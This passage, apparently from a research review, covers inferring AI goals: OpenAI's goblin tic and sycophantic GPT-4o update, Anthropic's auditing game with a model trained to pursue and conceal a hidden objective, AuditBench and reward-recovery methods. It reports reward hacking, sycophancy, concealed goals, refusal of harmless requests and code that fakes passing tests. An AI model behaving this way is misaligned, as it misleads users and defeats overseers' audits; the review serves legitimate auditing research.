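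In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) presents the same case as an example of detecting goal misgeneralization. But an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing another goal, and Langosco and colleagues counted getting stuck in CoinRun as a failure of capability. The case is therefore stronger evidence that people can find a fault by reading a policy before deployment than that they can find a wrong goal this way. Marton also notes that tree-based models struggle with complex inputs such as images and text, so the method would be hard to apply to CoinRun's pixels.

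### Predicting goals from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from the tasks it had trained on. They used 190 training pipelines to train 298 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others trained on one goal and then another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 test environments, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been training goals.

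The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave each object a score, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B is σ(score of A − score of B). Scores fitted to some choices correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

Their prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, calculates these scores from the training history. Let φ list an object's features, with 1 for each feature that is present and 0 for the others. The object's score is φ · Sw, where w is a list of ten numbers that change during training and S describes how readily the agent learns to value each feature. Training on a goal raises its score to approximately a fixed level, 1/τ, by changing w to

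w′ = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

As an invented example, suppose the level is 5, w starts at zero, and S has a weight of 1 for each colour and 2 for each shape, with no interaction between features.

| Training history | Score of red cross | Score of blue cross | Score of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Red ring | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 5.8 | 4 | 5 |

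The agents in the last two rows finished training with the same reward, which they received only for the red ring. Given a choice between the red cross and the red ring, the agent trained only on the ring chose the ring 98% of the time, while the agent trained on the cross first chose the cross 69% of the time. Brown and Young found that features learned in the first stage kept some of their value after the second, and that features shared by both goals made new features harder to learn.

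They fitted the 57 adjustable numbers in their method, including S, to data from the agents. When fitted only to agents with one training goal, the method still predicted the choices of agents with two goals better than the alternatives they tested. It also generalized from mazes without distracting objects to mazes with them. This is a stronger test of prediction than explaining a single known failure, because the method had to handle kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

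The results come from one type of network and one training algorithm in simple mazes, and most comparisons between training histories use a single run. A version of the method that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the order explains only a small part of the agents' preferences. Using the method on a new task would also require training many agents on that task to estimate S.

Even the relative importance of colour and shape may not carry over. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, which they attribute to the type of image-processing network they used. Langosco and colleagues used the same general type, but their agent chose the yellow gem over the red line.

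## ChatGPT's goblins: tracing a habit back to a reward signal

Brown and Young predicted what maze agents would pursue from the rewards the agents had trained on. OpenAI worked in the opposite direction, starting from an odd habit in ChatGPT and looking for the reward behind it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for one optional personality, but goblins also appeared in conversations where that reward had never applied.

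### From a word count to a personality

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI gives no absolute rates for "goblin", so the word may still have been rare. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that frequency alone can't identify a tic, because some contexts call for the word. OpenAI later classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

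Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared the personalities users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. But the concentration of goblin mentions in Nerdy doesn't show that a reward caused the habit either. Nerdy's system prompt, the instructions placed before each conversation, asked for playful language and could have produced goblins by itself. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected the training because mentions seemed to increase from one model to the next.

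### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

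This is an explanation of the reward, because it describes how the score varies with a property of the answer. Holding the task fixed rules out some other explanations. If the reward were higher for easy tasks or for questions about folklore, both groups of outputs would score higher.

OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets, the size of the difference or the results for the other rewards. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 favouring creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of 21 would favour creature words about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a more plausible one if OpenAI picked the most striking of many signals.

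The comparison doesn't control for other features of the answers. An answer with a goblin in it is probably also more playful, which the Nerdy reward was supposed to encourage. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how misleading such correlated features can be. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, and a reward model then appeared to penalize opening vowels. Having GPT-4o rewrite each review to change its first letter didn't fix this, because GPT-4o also corrected the typos. They therefore had it rewrite each review again to restore the original kind of opening, and compared the two rewrites. Neither contained the typos, and the estimated effect of the vowel fell to about zero.

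For goblins, a simpler test would be to swap only the word. The scores in this table are invented.

| Version of the same answer | If the reward responds to goblins | If it responds to playfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "A goblin is hiding in your formatting." | 7 | 7 |
| "A saboteur is hiding in your formatting." | 4 | 7 |
| "Your formatting contains an error." | 4 | 4 |

The goblin and the plain sentence differ by 3 points in both columns, so only the saboteur distinguishes the two explanations. OpenAI concluded that it had given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures, which is plausible, but it doesn't report a test of this kind.

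The distinction matters less for predicting what a policy will do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the formula for the optimal policy given earlier for chat assistants. Let g be 1 if an answer mentions a goblin and 0 otherwise. The change in the frequency of goblins is then

E_π[g] − E_start[g] = Cov_start(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance measures how much goblins and high rewards occur together in the starting model's answers, whatever the reason. Suppose that model gives plain answers 90% of the time, goblin jokes 2% and other jokes 8%. The reward is 2 for any joke and 0 for a plain answer, and β is 1. Training raises the share of goblin jokes from 2% to 9%, even though the reward does not depend on the word "goblin".

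However, engineers need to know the cause to repair the reward. In this example, other jokes rise to 36%, so penalizing goblins would leave most of the excess. Goblins also remain a fifth of all jokes, whereas a reward for the word "goblin" would have increased their share. OpenAI could have checked this in its training outputs without altering them.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. Yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without that prompt, which someone who had read the reward and knew where it applied might not have expected. The company therefore tracked how often the policy mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. For example, if they tripled from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, they might have tripled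 from 0.02% to 0.06% without it.

OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training. Another reward that slightly favoured creature words everywhere could also have produced parallel rises in their use. Training one copy of the model with the Nerdy reward and one without it would help settle the question, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

Under the Nerdy prompt, the habit was a mild case of reward hacking. If no reward encouraged it outside that prompt, its appearance there was closer to goal misgeneralization, though the term fits loosely because a verbal tic is hardly a goal.

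Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, taught small open models to mention goblins. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward. They trained each model under one system prompt, then tested it under that prompt and others. A Llama model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed largely confined to that prompt. In one experiment, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that line than under other prompts.

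Across 120 models and four kinds of behaviour, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt put the model in an internal state far from its default. The correlation between that distance and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

The result for the Nerdy line seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience, but a model's earlier training also matters. Zhao and colleagues first trained some models to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained them to do so again under a particular prompt.

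| Goblin training | Goblins under the particular prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Particular prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then particular prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the last row, the second round of training raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 points, though the same training alone had almost no effect on that rate. If ChatGPT already used a few creature metaphors in its ordinary answers, the Nerdy training may have spread them in a similar way. This is speculative, because these small models imitated answers that all contained goblins, while ChatGPT learned from rewards.

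Zhao and colleagues also observed a rewarded habit spreading. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems, with a flawed grader that accepted any solution if the model's own test function ran without an error. After training under a prompt for an expert programmer, the model paired a wrong solution with a passing test of its own in 49.8% of its answers. Under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward, the rate was 53.6%.

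### Reused outputs and the fixes

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward encourages a playful style and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and engineers use some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

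Once the goblins are in the examples, a model can learn the habit without being rewarded for it. An engineer could remove the Nerdy reward, inspect all the others and find nothing wrong while the model kept learning the habit from the examples. OpenAI doesn't say how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from these examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have contributed directly.

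OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training examples with creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, published the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

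In early May, the technology news site TidBITS (2026) described a ChatGPT conversation that still mentioned goblins repeatedly, including one that lived in the filesystem. A single conversation can't show how common these mentions were. It is also weak evidence about whether the training fixes worked, since the model may have been trained before them.

Zhao and colleagues tried to keep habits from spreading to other prompts by penalizing the model for changing how it answers when there is no system prompt. In the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant, the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt was 64.0%. In the programming experiment, the penalty reduced exploitation to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training. Engineers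 could use this method without knowing which habit to look for, though nobody has reported trying it on a system like ChatGPT.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A year before the goblin investigation, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

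The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In a shorter explanation published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its more detailed diagnosis an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward to confirm it.

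An invented example shows why inspecting each reward separately might not have been enough. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the total weight, the correction scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher overall. If that weight rises to 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points higher, so the model's incentive reverses even though neither reward has changed.

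OpenAI's checks before launch focused on the policy. Its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to judge such trials. Wu and colleagues summarize experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) with 2,405 participants. Validating advice made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but they rated the validating assistants more highly.

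Checking the combined reward beforehand would probably have given some warning. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. They then sampled several new answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the average scores had predicted, sycophancy increased with the number of samples on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and decreased on the rest. But they were selecting among finished answers, and the questions concerned facts, not anger or impulsive decisions.

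Checking whether the reward favours flattery more often than people do might have missed the problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in how sycophantic they were. People chose the sycophantic version about 50% of the time, and reward models chose it about as often. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Comparing only these overall rates would have flagged the judges and passed the reward models, even though the reward models disagreed with the human majority on a substantial share of individual pairs. Shapira and colleagues' test avoids this weakness because it checks whether the reward favours agreement with a false belief, regardless of how many people like the answer.

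After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behaviour problems could block a launch. It had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, so its engineers could have checked before training whether the combined reward favoured sycophantic answers. They had no similar reason to check whether a reward favoured mentions of goblins until the models started talking about them.

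## A hidden objective: auditing a model trained to exploit reward-model biases

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward but had no known answer to check this against. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), Anthropic researchers created a case with a known answer by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it, and three did.

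### Fifty-two invented biases

The hidden objective was to write whatever reward models score highly, even where the scores are mistaken. Marks and colleagues call this reward-model sycophancy. They started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller chat models, and invented 52 biases that reward models might have. One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish.

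The team then generated many documents that treated these biases as established facts. The documents looked like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, and they referred to a fictional University of Oxford study that supposedly discovered the biases. Training on the documents taught the model about the biases but didn't make it exploit them. The team trained that behavior with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the 52 biases.

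At this point the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores. So the team also trained it never to give this as a reason for its behavior, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

The researchers held the other five biases out of training to test what the model had learned. One was that reward models give a poem a higher score when it is followed by an extra verse about the poem itself. Training never rewarded such verses, but the finished model wrote them. It also exploited the other held-out biases, as well as new ones that it learned about only from the prompt. Chocolate in a recipe and an extra verse after a poem have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score both highly. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the general objective of scoring well with reward models.

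### What the reward and the behaviour each leave out

A perfect account of the training reward would have listed the 47 biases and the penalty for admissions, but it would not have revealed the general objective, because a model with 47 separate habits could earn the same reward. As in CoinRun, a model with the general objective and one with separate habits would behave differently only in situations that training did not cover.

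Chocolate in sushi, film recommendations after a biology lesson and decimal places on whole numbers would look like unrelated quirks to an auditor who studied only the model's behaviour. The auditor could list the quirks that came up, but would have no reason to expect others.

To predict chocolate from the objective "please reward models", an auditor must also know what the model has learned about reward models. The table shows what an auditor could predict from each kind of information in an idealized case where the model exploits every bias it knows about.

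| What the auditor knows | Chocolate in a recipe (trained) | Verse about a poem (held out) | New bias described in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training reward | Predicted | Missed | Missed |
| Quirks seen in conversation | Predicted if a recipe came up | Predicted if a poem came up | Missed |
| Objective, but not the documents | Missed | Missed | Predicted |
| Objective and documents | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted |

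Adding chocolate is reward hacking, since the reward favoured something no user wants. The extra verse received no reward in training, so it is closer to goal misgeneralization, though the reward was also wrong. Researchers call behaviour *reward-seeking* when it depends on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The next section covers attempts to measure reward-seeking in models that were not deliberately built to have it.

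### The blind auditing game

The organizers gave the teams different levels of access to the model and its training data. Three teams could search a representative sample of the data, and the fourth could not. After a period of open investigation, the organizers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to say that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and list the biases.

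Of the four teams, only the three with training data succeeded. The best-performing team found the crucial documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes.

Interviews with the model produced hints of its hidden objective. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Auditors also wrote the first words of some of its answers, a technique called prefilling. When these words looked like private notes about what to avoid mentioning, the model sometimes continued by naming reward models.

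The breakthrough was finding the small set of documents about reward-model biases, because a team that had them could read the list of biases or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. Access to training data therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as any method of explaining the policy. But only four teams took part, and Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance.

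### From a feature to a hypothesis to a test

In the winning search, which took 90 minutes, the researcher applied sparse autoencoders, described earlier for reward models, to the policy itself. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features activated. One of these features activated most strongly on training documents about reward-model biases, which suggested that the model's quirks came from exploiting those biases.

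Marks and colleagues were astonished at first, because the method seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. They then tried the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found the same kind of documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents discuss unwanted behaviour in AI systems, so finding the documents did not require looking inside the model.

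The case is harder when an auditor starts from a quirk, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, and wants to know why it is there. Searching the training data for similar text returns more recipes. While the model writes the recipe, features about cooking are active, as expected, but so are some about reward-model biases. The auditor can switch these bias features on and off to test whether they helped cause the chocolate. Marks and colleagues did this and found that they had.

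Interpretability researchers later ran similar tests on the same model with a method related to sparse autoencoders. They suppressed several bias features and recorded how the model's answers changed.

| Request | Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Begins a verse about the poem (held out) | About 48% | About 12% |
| Name some top law schools | Advises calling 911 about crimes (held out) | 42% | 6% |
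| Name some top law schools | Urges the user to vote (trained) | 56% | 0% |
| Best soup ingredient, in one word | Recommends chocolate (trained) | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The features affected both trained and held-out behaviours, as expected if the model had learned the general objective. The main feature was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever their topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format.

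In the soup example, however, the strongest influences on "chocolate" came from features for ordinary cooking, which did not depend on the bias features. Training had apparently taught the model both the general objective and a direct habit of mentioning chocolate, so an auditor who explained every chocolate recipe by the objective would be partly wrong.

### How much the documents gave away

This case was easier than a real audit. The researchers planted the objective, so the teams knew there was something to find. A small part of the training data also described the biases in plain words. If a model acquired an objective through reinforcement learning alone, its training data might contain no such description.

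Marks adds that the documents probably also made the objective easier to extract from the model. The model writes about reward-model biases in 2.4% of its outputs when given an empty prompt. He expects this rate would have been near zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training data.

### An auditor that listed 139 quirks

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) repeats the game with an AI agent as the auditor. Unlike a human auditor, who knows the answer after playing once, the agent can play repeatedly because each new copy starts without that knowledge. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and view its features. It won 13% of the time. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the team ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and semantic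 search were key to winning. The team had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

A transcript published by Anthropic shows how an agent can find the evidence and still settle on a poor explanation. The agent first suspected that a reward model had taught the target a commercial bias. By turn 132, it had found the fictional Oxford study and attributed the target's quirks to it. It then kept testing new subjects, and by turn 779 it had decided that the quirks came from many kinds of fabricated training content. Its report lists 139 behaviours, from avoiding semicolons in JavaScript to giving several examples where one would do.

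The agent moved away from the reward-model explanation partly because quirks appeared in answers about beekeeping and sewing, which it thought no study of reward models would cover. But a bias towards unnecessary decimal places applies to any answer that contains a number, including one about beekeeping. The report correctly attributes the behaviour partly to fabricated documents, but it doesn't identify what the model was trying to achieve, so it gives no way to predict a 140th quirk.

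### An open replication

Outside researchers could not study the original model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar one from Llama 3.3 70B and released it. They used the same documents but simplified the later training. For each prompt, they generated several answers and scored each by how many biases it exploited. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better answer in a pair over the worse one. As before, they held out five biases.

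After DPO, the model exploited the held-out biases more than before. When trained instead with supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone, it exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less. Both methods used answers selected by the same scoring rule, so an auditor who knew only that rule could not have told which model exploited biases more broadly.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter caused the difference. The filter was supposed to remove every example in which a held-out bias could apply, but it may have missed some in which the model had not applied the bias. Fine-tuning on those examples would teach the model not to apply it. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so a pair in which neither answer applies the held-out bias teaches the model nothing about it.

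The replication may not have fully reproduced the objective. In one test, the model is given a news article saying that somebody prefers a feature, such as bullet points, and then answers a question about another article. A model whose objective is to please reward models should adopt the feature more often when the article attributes the preference to a reward model than when it attributes it to, say, an academic reviewer. This difference grew by 11 percentage points during training in the original Haiku model. In the Llama model it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The Llama model may have learned to follow the biases in the documents without learning to please reward models as such.

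The replica was also harder to question. One technique, which makes the model write the next message as if it were the user, revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples from the original model. Another, which asks the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant, did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the replica, which had been trained more heavily against confessing.

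A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary Llama still revealed a feature linked to the biases. The team found it by adding up each feature's activity across many prompts and examining the 20 strongest. The feature was active exactly where the model exploited a bias, such as when recommending a film or encouraging the user to vote, and also on the documents about the Oxford study. In ordinary Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers recognized its new role because they already knew the biases, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor. An auditor who relied on the feature's usual meaning could easily have missed it.

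### AuditBench: fifty-six models with something to hide

Auditing a single model isn't enough to learn which auditing methods work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. None of these behaviours came from training on a reward function, so an auditor can explain only the policy and its training data.

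Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from 40,000 documents describing it. The team then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method, KTO, penalizes confessions directly, while the weaker one only gives the model example answers that don't confess. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this step, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%.

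The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one extra tool in most conditions. It investigated each model 16 times per tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Has the model continue many varied texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
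| Scaffolded user sampling | Has it write the user's messages in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Starts its answers in many different ways | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | Reports on conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes internal activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. All three are "scaffolded", which means that a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs and the auditor receives all the results. Without scaffolding, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

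Tools that use the model's internals helped most on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% across five such tools. On models with the stronger protection, the tools made the auditor slightly worse on average. For the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger protection, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Since Marks and colleagues also trained their model on documents, success in the original game may be weak evidence about harder cases.

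Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but made a large difference in one case. The chat-only auditor found that a model had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. When given a list of active features, several of them about regulation and AI governance, the auditor asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 runs. Scaffolded text completion and prefilling each exposed it in 15 runs.

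### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using an agent, whether each tool's output contained useful evidence. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's results, partly because the agent didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

A tool can also distract the agent. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. Agents with summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

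Even relevant evidence may not lead to the right hypothesis. One model writes code that returns the expected test results for impossible problems, then presents it as a complete solution. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. In response, the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding but never tried an impossible problem. As with saliency maps in Atari, an investigator can have an accurate map of what is active without knowing which experiment to run.

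A stronger auditor might close some of this gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) avoids the problem by training an add-on that makes models report their own learned behaviours. With it, AuditBench's agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method in that evaluation. The advantage may be small, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for scaffolded text completion.

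Some of the audited behaviours may also be weaker than their labels suggest. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, using an unmodified Qwen 3 14B as the control. Only seven showed their stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it and clearly more often than the control did. The main AuditBench results come from Llama models, which did show their behaviours more often than ordinary Llama. Still, if a behaviour is rare, an auditor's failure to find it is hard to interpret.

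### A fault that nobody planted

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues also had a language model search 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the audited model failed to stop at the end of its answer and went on to invent the user's reply. Nearly all these cases came from models trained with KTO.

The researchers found that an average of 11.2% of the examples in the KTO training data had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a set of test prompts, and the few remaining cases were false alarms. This case involved no hidden objective, but the retraining gives stronger evidence of the cause than OpenAI reported for the goblins.

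## Language models: inferring the goal from behaviour and from beliefs about the grader

The successful teams in the auditing game had documents that described the biases their model exploited. Most language models have no such documents, so researchers have tried to infer the goal from what the model does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would have produced a policy's behaviour. A newer test, by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changes what a model believes its grader rewards and measures how much its behaviour changes.

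### From a trained policy back to a reward

The section on chat assistants gave the optimal policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model: π = π_start · exp(βr) / Z. That formula predicts the policy from the reward. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · [log(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)) + log Z(x)]

An engineer who can read both models' probabilities can calculate the log-ratio without seeing the reward. If training raises the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.3, the log-ratio is log 3, or about 1.10. Here are the log-ratios for an invented prompt with three possible answers.

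| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.15 |

The trained model still writes C most often, but A has the highest score because its probability rose the most.

The other two terms are usually unknown. β sets the scale of the rewards, and log Z(x) adds the same constant to every answer to a given prompt. With β at 1, rewards of 6.10, 4.31 and 4.85 would have produced the same policy as rewards equal to the log-ratios in the table. An engineer can conclude that training favoured A over B, but not that A scored well in absolute terms or better than an answer to another prompt.

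A log-ratio also explains little by itself, since it only measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. Researchers train a separate reward model to reproduce these differences in likelihood, then examine that model to find out what the favoured answers have in common.

### An early attempt on toxic text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used reinforcement learning to make the models write less toxic text. They then paired non-toxic text from each trained model with toxic text from the same model before this training, and trained a scoring layer to rank the non-toxic text higher. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

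The choice of pairs makes these figures hard to interpret. A scoring layer that sees non-toxic text on one side and toxic text on the other will learn about toxicity regardless of the trained model's goal. The larger model's results add to this doubt, because its recovered reward was more accurate than the smaller model's even though training had barely changed it, lowering its probability of toxic output from 23.65% to 22.16% on one benchmark. The policy's behaviour did have some influence, because the smaller model's recovered reward did no better than guessing when the original training had gone badly.

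### Recovering five known rewards

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, removed the need to sort the text by toxicity. Their method needs only samples from the two models. For each prompt, it collects one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model, and a reward network with about 98 million parameters learns to pick out the trained model's answer. The network's probability for answer i is

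P(i) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(x, yⱼ))

where the sum runs over all five answers. The best possible scores for this task are the log-ratios, plus any constant for the prompt. To see why, suppose a set contains only answers A and B from the table, one from each model. The probability that the trained model wrote A and the starting model wrote B is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A therefore came from the trained model with odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. The formula gives the same answer from the log-ratios, since exp(1.10) is 3, exp(−0.69) is 0.5, and 3/3.5 is 86%.

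Beigi and colleagues tested the method on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 that they had trained on five known reward models. About 50,000 comparisons were enough, and doubling that number hardly helped. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and was lowest for ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives in a way that depends on the prompt. The recovered and true rewards were higher for the same answer in 84% to 88% of pairs, which is probably the fairer measure because the method leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt.

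The team also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answers to those of the original trained model in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. This shows that the recovered reward works as a training signal, but it is weak evidence that the reward responds to the right properties of an answer. A policy trained with DPO, which learns no separate reward model, came slightly closer to the original than one trained on a recovered reward, at 49.6% against 48.1%.

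### Finding reward hacking in the recovered reward

A recovered reward is useful to an overseer if it shows which rewarded properties are flaws. Beigi and colleagues split their recovered reward into sparse-autoencoder features, as other researchers have done with ordinary reward models. They then looked for features whose contribution to the reward was at least two standard deviations above normal in a small set of answers already known to be reward hacking. For a model that had learned to pad its answers, they found 22 such features, related to verbosity, restatement, caveats and list-like padding.

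The points from these features served as a detector. The table gives the probability that each detector scores a random hacked answer above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Kind of reward hacking | Recovered features | Reward used in training | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test case | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Padding | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

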